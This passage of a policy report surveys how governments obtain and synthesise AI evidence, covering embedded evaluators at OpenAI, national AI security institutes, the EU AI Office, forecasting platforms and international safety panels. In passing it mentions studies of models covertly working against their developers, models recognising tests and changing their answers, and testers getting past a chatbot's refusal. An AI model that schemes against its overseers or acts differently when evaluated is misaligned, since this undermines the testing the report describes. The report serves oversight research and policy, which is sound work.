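| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
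| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | It can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns |

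The embedded assessments at OpenAI had barely begun by the end of November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot starts in early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will stay for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gave no start date.

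Some publication terms are good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its evidence. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on discussing internal models is a more serious problem. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and Wijk and colleagues could describe its behaviour, but under Transluce's terms they could not have published those results. A government would also look to internal models for early signs of danger, since the public has not used them yet.

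Critics say the arrangement gives assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

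*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation can hardly insist on examining the subject it would most like to avoid. A legal audit could fill that gap.

### Disclosing how far AI research is automated

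IFP's proposals of August 2026 deal with a question that evaluators at one company cannot answer, which is how quickly the whole industry is handing its research over to AI. IFP wants companies to disclose five kinds of information:

- how capable AI is in general and what drives its progress, for example how much reinforcement learning adds;
- how well AI performs the tasks that make up AI research;
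- how far each company has automated its own research, including how often people step in and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones;
- how each company manages the risks of automation, and what has gone wrong;
- the documents that set out how its models should behave.

The gap between internal and public models may be the most useful thing for a government to know, because it indicates how much warning officials can expect before a new ability reaches the public. IFP would leave the first three kinds to voluntary disclosure and use the law for risk management, incidents and the documents on behaviour. It supports the relevant parts of several federal bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of using models internally, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting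 Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

Companies will object that the figures are trade secrets or would help China. IFP replies that most leading American and Chinese companies probably already know the industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest in knowing about each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial interest in secrecy. It accepts an exception for recent breakthroughs, and notes that OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-3 in 2020. The reply is stronger for broad trends than for details such as how a company divides its computing power between kinds of training, which could show rivals where the company expects the next gains.

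The bigger weakness is that companies currently disclose this information only voluntarily. They sometimes release useful numbers, as OpenAI did in November with data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. thezvi called that release an excellent sign. But companies can choose when to publish and how to define a measure, so they can pick the version that suits them. Anthropic reports the share of research that Claude leads and OpenAI reports days of agent work, so nobody can compare the two. Investors might also welcome a high figure, and rivals might respond to it by automating faster.

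Making the figures compulsory would solve only part of this. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that mandatory reporting can reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. A company could also meet a vague requirement with a number that means little. Common definitions would help, and so would someone able to check the figures against the companies' work. IFP suggests that CAISI post its own staff inside the companies, which would let the government check the figures without making trade secrets public.

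## Which institutions carry questions from governments to researchers?

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI themselves. Jack Clark had asked Congress for something similar in 2018, before he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jess Whittlestone worked at the University of Cambridge. They expected measurement inside government to suit policymakers better, because officials would choose what to measure and work closely with the people doing it. Those people would also become experts whom other departments could consult. A government with its own tools could reuse them when the question changed, and would depend less on outsiders.

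Universities and companies could still do some of the work, provided the government set the objectives and kept the main data and tools. Whittlestone and Clark pointed to a 2019 study in which NIST tested more than 100 facial recognition systems and found that they performed differently across demographic groups. They wanted governments to make such measurements continuously. For the minister interested in caseworkers, that would mean running the same benefit-claims test on every new system.

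Without this, they predicted, companies would know more and more things that governments didn't, and lawmakers would be caught by surprise and write rules in a hurry. Industry would also pay for its own measurements, which would serve its commercial interests.

Britain opened its AI institute in November 2023, and the United States followed within months. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades AI models in selected areas on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Britain also has an AI Economics Institute, which studies jobs, productivity and living standards and will get another £23 million over three years. The minister's question about caseworkers would probably go there.

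In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark focused mostly on AI systems already on sale and wrote that governments would need no more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. The national AI institutes instead concentrate on severe risks from the most advanced models and test many of them before release. This lets them spot dangers earlier, but in Britain and the United States they need the company's permission to test a model before release. The prediction about industry money has partly come true, since an industry body helped pay for the largest public trial on AI and biology.

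The table compares the main channels by who sets the question, who pays, how long an answer takes and who decides whether to publish it.

| Channel | Who sets the question | Who pays | Time to an answer | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff, within priorities that ministers and security agencies influence | UK government | Often weeks for a new model, longer for research | The institute, subject to security and its agreements with companies |
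| US testing centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | US government | Around a model's release | White House officials, who have halted publication |
| EU AI Office and Joint Research Centre | The AI Act and Commission officials | EU budget | About ten months for the expert pool on compute | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Grant calls | The funder chooses the theme and researchers propose the study | Governments, philanthropies and companies | One year to several | Usually the researchers |
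| Government forecasting programmes | Officials and programme staff | Mostly intelligence and defence budgets | Days or weeks | The agency, which may classify the forecasts |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Its staff and a board of parliamentarians and outside experts | Parliament, with outside money for some fellows | Months | The office, after outside review |
| US Government Accountability Office | Congressional committees, or a law | Congress | Often a year or more for a full assessment | The office, though whoever requested the work can delay release by 30 days |
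| Fellows and seconded staff | The office they join | Governments, universities, learned societies or philanthropies | Minutes to days | Nobody, as a rule, because the advice stays private |

### The UK AI Security Institute

Ministers set the institute's general direction. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes. The government said at the time that the institute would not focus on bias, which Whittlestone and Clark had used as their main example of something worth measuring.

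Staff have more say over which research to do within that direction. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, says they favour risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced systems make those risks worse. They also consider whether a government body is best placed to work on the solution. The agenda covers cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, systems that act on their own, the wider effects on society, and manipulation.

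Some of the institute's questions come from other parts of government. For example, it works with the Home Office and the police to map how offenders might use AI. Its staff and government partners wrote a set of requests for criminal help, including one about embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests many times, put them to several models and had another model grade each reply as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. The test covered only single text messages, and it measured whether a model would comply, which is easier to test than whether its advice would work.

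Outsiders can't tell how much the departments steer the agenda, because the institute keeps some of its objectives and methods secret. The published version leaves out all details of the institute's work on dangerous science.

The AI Security Institute is well funded for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 it said it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. That October HM Treasury promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over what period. The industry association techUK, which had lobbied for more money for the institute, called the increase "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies may support the funding because they want a credible tester to reassure their customers, or because they prefer voluntary testing to a regulator with legal powers.

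The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, because British law does not oblige them to provide it. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Star in May 2026, described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but they warn that its access has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. If the institute openly campaigned for binding rules, companies might be less willing to share their models.

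Many of the AI Security Institute's staff used to work for the companies whose models they test. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser and had previously led OpenAI's governance team. She has since become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute could hardly test advanced AI without people who have built it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that such people accept lower pay to join. A tester might still be lenient with former colleagues or a possible future employer. There is no public evidence of this, and the institute has reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

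The AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000 for work on threats such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the project's first 60 grants and said that new partners, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, had raised the project's total funding to £27 million. AI companies are therefore helping to fund a government programme on their own technical problems.

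### From a worry about cyberattacks to a published result

The institute's work on cyberattacks can be followed almost from beginning to end.

1. Staff worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyberattacks, and with other government experts to identify ways AI could cause serious harm, such as attacks on critical national infrastructure.
2. They worked out which abilities an AI model would need for each, and how much expertise an attacker would need to draw those abilities out.
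3. They built more than 80 automated tests. Because such tests often miss what a skilled attacker could achieve, specialists also probed the models by hand. The 2025 agenda promised harder tests that would simulate whole company networks.
4. In late 2026 they tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It beat their most advanced cyber test in five hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. They had expected to go on using that test for months.
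5. They gave the findings to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before he made a statement on a Monday about keeping humans in control of AI, and published them on the Tuesday.

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that his remarks drew on research by the AI Security Institute. The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to under five months. Its directors also published a letter to him on 30 November, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

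Here a government concern led to the research, and the result reached the head of government within days. It is less certain that the result changed what he did. A large AI-assisted attack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, leaving millions of people without much of the online benefits system, so Burnham had reason to speak about AI anyway. The NCSC responded to the test by urging organisations to disconnect anything that didn't need to be online. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technologists, said that none of this advice was new but that it had become more urgent.

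The NCSC also stressed that the tested model lacked the public version's barriers to cyberattacks. The result therefore matters mainly if someone steals the model or gets round those barriers.

### The American centre

The US centre that tests AI models, CAISI, has a similar job and much less money. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, so all five leading American developers had agreed to voluntary testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. A task force of national security experts from across the government gives CAISI regular feedback, which lets other agencies influence what it tests. In March,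 CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to test AI "within real federal workflows," as FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports. This is close to the test the minister needs for benefits caseworkers, though the General Services Administration did not say whether it would publish the results.

White House officials then had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. In June they told it to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing them.

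By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cites two former officials who said staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

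The Associated Press reported that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the findings to please the industry, while other people think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen. CAISSI can still test models in private, which may be enough for a president deciding how to treat a particular model. But members of Congress, state regulators and anyone choosing a model to buy now learn much less.

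The United States has also handled ties to industry differently from Britain. In April the White House forced out a new director of the centre, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Setting rules on shares and waiting periods in advance would be a fairer way to handle such conflicts than dismissal, and would make it easier to recruit the next expert.

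### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, and many of its questions come from the AI Act. Officials need to know which models exceed the compute threshold, whether a developer's evaluations are adequate, and what counts as a serious incident. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help, whereas the British and American institutes have to ask developers for access.

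The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, brings these legal questions to researchers, as it did through its expert pool on training computation. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers and can formally alert the AI Office to a danger at the European level. The independence requirement avoids the British conflict of interest but rules out many of the people who know the newest models best.

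The AI Office has stronger powers than its British counterpart but has published much less about what particular models can do. This is partly because its enforcement powers are new. Its staff must also be ready to defend their decisions in court, which tends to make an organisation careful about what it publishes.

### Research funders

A grant call lets a government put a question to many researchers at once. Officials describe a problem, researchers propose ways to study it, and reviewers choose among the proposals. The researchers usually decide what to publish, so the public is more likely to see an unwelcome result than if officials had done the work. But officials lose some control over the question, because a good researcher will interpret the call to fit what she already wanted to study. The answer may also arrive after the minister has left office.

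Public calls for research proposals can also reflect private funders' priorities. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Part of the money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Public reviewers assessed the proposals, which limits a donor's influence over individual grants, but the donor still influences which subjects get funded.

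Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab raises a similar concern. It will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will need such models, and the credits cost the companies less than their face value. But if the lab's scientists find that one of these models is dangerous, they will be criticising a company whose products they rely on.

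### Government forecasting programmes

Intelligence agencies have tried to get faster answers by asking crowds. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of world events. The questions had clear deadlines and outcomes, so IARPA could score every team. The Good Judgment team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so well that IARPA stopped funding its rivals after two years. The people now called superforecasters came from this tournament.

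The American intelligence services also ran a classified prediction market in which staff could forecast events. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found in 2018 that it was more accurate than the forecasts implied by analysts' written reports. The reports seldom gave probabilities, though, so other analysts had to infer them, which weakens the comparison. The market closed in 2020 despite the favourable result. Laura Resnick Samotin and her colleagues interviewed people familiar with it and found that organisational obstacles had kept it from becoming part of normal work.

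Britain started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. The Economist reported a year later that about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. Participation was high, but these figures don't show that the forecasts changed any policymaker's decision.

CSET's Foretell platform, which dealt with AI more directly, moved to the University of Maryland as INFER and later to the research organisation RAND. The minister could use such a platform to learn within a fortnight what a crowd thinks about benefits caseworkers. But the crowd would have no new test results, so its forecast would be only as good as the existing evidence.

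### Advice to legislatures

Most of these channels serve presidents, ministers and regulators. Legislators also need technical advice, particularly to question what the government tells them. The US Congress once got such advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which Clark had suggested reviving. Committees requested most of the office's studies, and a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups, and its reports were public.

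A full study often took more than a year, and some members of Congress complained that reports came too late for the vote. Some Republicans also distrusted the office after it criticised President Reagan's missile defence plan. After Republicans won control of Congress, they closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Its supporters said that one warning, about a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration, had saved $368 million. If so, that study saved enough to fund the office for more than a decade, though it was the supporters' most favourable example.

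The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team that writes long assessments as well as two-page briefings for members who need information sooner. That year, at Congress's request, the National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the technical advice Congress receives and recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving the old office.

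Unlike the American testing centre, the GAO is independent of the White House, which cannot stop it publishing. But it has no special access to AI companies' models. When it assessed the environmental effects of generative AI in 2025, it could offer only rough estimates because companies generally did not report how much energy and water they used.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is best known for its four-page briefings. Staff base these on published research and interviews, then send them to outside experts for review. A briefing usually takes a few months. POST doesn't run tests itself, but a good briefing can show MPs that nobody knows the answer to a question, and a committee can then press the government to find out. Doctoral students write some of the briefings during placements of about three months, often funded by a research council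 or learned society.

### People who cross over

Fellowships place technical experts in congressional offices, where they can help staff who have only a day to amend a bill. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, usually for a year. TechCongress, a newer programme, does the same for technologists. Fellows also learn what legislators need, and can take that knowledge back to a university or laboratory.

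The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, with much of its money coming from Open Philanthropy. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working for senators involved in AI legislation, and quoted critics who feared that the fellows would promote Open Philanthropy's concern with extreme risks. Horizon replied that it did not direct the fellows' work. A congressional office with a small budget will welcome a free expert, but it may not notice that all the free experts have similar views about which risks matter. Adding funders with different priorities would help more than banning the fellowships, because a ban would leave these offices relying on lobbyists for expertise.

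Another American scheme, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofit organisations, which may keep paying some or all of their salaries. It excludes for-profit companies, so an AI company cannot lend an employee to a regulator this way. An employee can still resign, join the government and later return to the company.

Evaluations of these fellowship programmes are weak. Organisers often count how many fellows stay in public service, which measures recruitment but not whether laws improve. A fairer test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that applied for one but didn't get one.

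Tantum Collins worked at DeepMind and later on AI at the White House. In Wiblin and Harris's *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (2023), he described major gaps between how people in government and people in technology use language and think about problems. Before joining the government, he himself thought the Department of Energy mainly dealt with things like wind farms, when it also handles much of the country's nuclear security. He advised technical people to read political news, avoid abstractions and connect their subject to what officials already care about. For example, they could present leadership in AI safety as good for national prestige in the competition with China.

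That advice would get officials to listen to a researcher, but Collins warned against taking it too far. An official who hears about safety only as a way to beat China may drop it as soon as it seems to slow her own country down.

In a 2019 80,000 Hours interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, Jack Clark called himself a "translator". He said technology companies traditionally sent a lobbyist or former politician to speak to officials. That person didn't really understand where the technology was going and relied on an engineer at headquarters who didn't know how governments make decisions. Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers himself. He found that they wanted to know about the next four or five years but rarely met anyone who could give them a coherent technical account of that period.

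A translator employed by a company also represents it, as Clark then represented OpenAI. Someone like him may give an official a clear and honest explanation and still say too little about the problems his employer would rather not discuss. The explanations he described also went mostly from the laboratory to the government. The minister's question about caseworkers reaches a researcher only if the translator brings it back from the meeting and finds someone willing to work on it.

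## Which institutions bring the findings together for governments?

If the minister's question about benefits caseworkers does reach researchers, she may get back a dozen studies that contradict one another. Some will have tested systems that nobody uses any more, and she cannot spend a month finding out which to believe. She needs an evidence synthesis, in which someone systematically gathers the studies, weighs them and reports what they show together. For AI this means a great deal of reading, since NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, had more than 25,000 submissions in 2025.

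### Gathering evidence and reaching agreement

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between evidence, synthesis and consensus. Researchers produce evidence when they run a trial or test a model. A synthesis collects such results, and it can be good even if its main finding is that experts disagree. Scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field as rigorous evidence builds up, and to reach it they have to debate the evidence as well as read it. Bommasani concludes that AI has many sources of evidence, few good syntheses and no established way to form a consensus for policymakers.

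Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, wants the NeurIPS conference to fill this gap. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so it could involve many scientists, who would then have reason to accept the outcome. Its reputation would also help persuade governments. He would start small, with a standing working group, a call for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting results, and conference debates with surveys to measure how far people agree.

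He suggests two topics. The first is which tests count as the "state of the art" that the EU's AI Act requires. The second is thresholds for which models a rule covers, since researchers disagree about relying on training computation. An organised discussion might at least turn up options legislators have overlooked, such as a threshold based on the company instead of the model.

Many AI researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he would limit the exercise to questions that need scientific expertise, which excludes whether governments should regulate AI. Others will say the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others consider it a normal technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and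 that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure progress. His answer works well for choosing tests, but it helps the minister less, because the minister asked about the pace of progress and experts disagree about that.

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because AI companies help to fund NeurIPS and employ many of the people who attend. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts much as it does in peer review. However, a reviewer can step aside from one paper, but a company's researcher has a stake in almost any statement about which tests the law should require. The conference's expertise is also uneven, since its members can judge a benchmark but have no special knowledge of whether a benefits office will trust an AI system or whether a novice can grow a virus.

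### How the International AI Safety Report works

Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report, which he helped write, the best synthesis available. It began in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments wanted a shared scientific account of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a permanent international home.

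The first full report came out in January 2025. The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, addresses three questions:

- What can general-purpose AI do now, and how might that change?
- What emerging risks does it pose?
- What ways of managing those risks exist, and how well do they work?

"Emerging risks" are those from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the writers narrowed the scope to the subjects where evidence is scarcest. On these subjects, governments face what the writers call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may produce a useless or harmful policy, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The three questions suit readers in many countries with different laws. None concerns a particular decision, so a minister has to pick out the parts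 relevant to hers.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries listed in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States. The company reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies know a great deal that they have not published, and they can point out a mistake in a draft without sharing the data that would correct it.

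The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for handling disagreement in the first report. Bengio had to seek agreement within the advisory panel. If that failed, he decided the wording himself, and members who objected could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government could therefore block a finding. The rules also required the writers to state where experts agree, where they disagree, and why.

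The same rules also bar policy recommendations. This lets a country that wants binding regulation and one that opposes it accept the same account of the evidence. Research also cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. Bengio favours an international agreement on AI, but in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* he said so as a researcher, not as the report's chair. Bengio and colleagues do still give some advice, calling contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", though few governments would object to it.

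### What the 2026 edition says about progress to 2030

Bengio and colleagues conclude that by 2030 progress could plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and that experts agree little on which is most likely. Developers have increased the computation used to train the largest models about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Bengio and colleagues don't expect limits on chips or energy to stop this growth before 2030, although the largest training runs may by then need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough to power millions of American homes. Continued investment is less certain, since the computation for a leading training run already costs about $500 million and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

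The chapter gives two figures for how much training computation could grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, 125-fold takes three years and 3,000-fold takes about five. An official planning for 2030 would want to know which figure to use.

For this edition the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, worked with the writers on four scenarios.

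| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could come about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs close supervision | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls sharply | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer but is poor at learning new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains, and investors become cautious | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
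| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction | Training runs keep growing, and researchers overcome current weaknesses | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, and sets and revises its own plans | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

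The table would help a minister test a plan. A retraining scheme for caseworkers looks premature in the first scenario and late in the fourth. But the OECD presents all four as plausible without giving probabilities, so the minister still needs someone to estimate whether the chance is above her 30% threshold.

Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) fill a small part of the gap. In a pilot study, participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. So part of the disagreement is probably about how good AI will become at research, which experiments can measure.

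### How quickly a synthesis goes out of date

The 2026 edition came out in February and covered evidence published before December 2025. It included an FRI forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI. That tier consists of research-level problems, so the model has very probably passed 75% on the undergraduate-level ones too.

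In October 2025 the writers published the first of their "Key Updates", short reports between the annual ones. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. The first update covered new capabilities and the growing tendency of models to recognise a test and change their answers, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A second, in November, covered risk management. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* reports that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked.

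Updates let a synthesis include new studies sooner, but they don't make the research itself faster. The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory used models from mid-2025, so an update written in late 2026 would still have to rely on that trial or leave the question open.

AI may speed up the gathering of findings. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas, 2026) describes a method for the early stage, when officials and researchers are still deciding what a review should cover. A researcher runs a broad search and sorts a hundred or more of the results by hand. The team checks whether a language model sorts the same results well enough, and if it does, the model sorts the rest. This produces a rough map of how many studies exist on each part of a subject, which the officials and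 researchers then discuss.

In one English case, health officials wanted evidence on AI for office work in doctors' surgeries. The map indicated at least ten times as many studies on clinical uses. After discussing this, the officials kept their original question, with a clearer idea of why. Hollands and colleagues have described only two cases, both their own and recounted from memory, and they call the method's wider potential "largely unassessed", so governments should not yet rely on it for a finished synthesis.

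### The UN and EU panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026), and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research and report once a year. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Innovation Network) describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific".

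The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects and a full report for the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

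Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. His experience probably helped it produce a report within five months of its appointment. His role in both reports also makes it easier to divide the work between them, but it means governments shouldn't treat agreement between the two as fully independent confirmation.

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the EU's AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and helps it develop ways of testing them. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel. If the panel formally alerts the office to a model, the Commission can apply the stricter rules to that model even if its training computation was below the threshold.

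| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The chair chooses the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | The European Commission |
| Powers over companies | None | None | Can alert the AI Office and ask the Commission to demand information |
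| Public results | Two full reports and two interim updates by February 2026 | One preliminary report | No alert or assessment publicly known |
| Role in new research | Reviews research, and has worked with others on forecasts and scenarios | Reviews existing research | Helps to develop tests; the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model |

None of the three has a budget for commissioning studies from universities. The EU panel comes closest to producing evidence, and it is the only one with a legal way to get information that companies have not published. If its members suspect that a developer's tests missed something, they can ask the Commission to demand the records, though any trade secrets would stay confidential.

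### How far the climate comparison goes

People who design such bodies usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. When the UK government announced the AI report's principles, it said it had drawn on the IPCC's practice. Bommasani also takes the IPCC as his model.

Much of the comparison between the IPCC and an AI panel holds. The IPCC, founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Governments and organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau of experts selects authors from among them. The authors review published work and describe the evidence without prescribing policy. They seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, and they express doubt in standard terms, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An AI panel could adopt standard terms immediately, which would prevent misunderstandings like President Kennedy's over a "fair chance"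 at the Bay of Pigs.

The IPCC's schedule would be too slow for AI. The IPCC has produced six full assessments, about one every six years, and a six-year-old assessment of AI would describe GPT-3. The schedule works for climate science because its main findings change more slowly. In 1990 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its 2013 report gave the same range.

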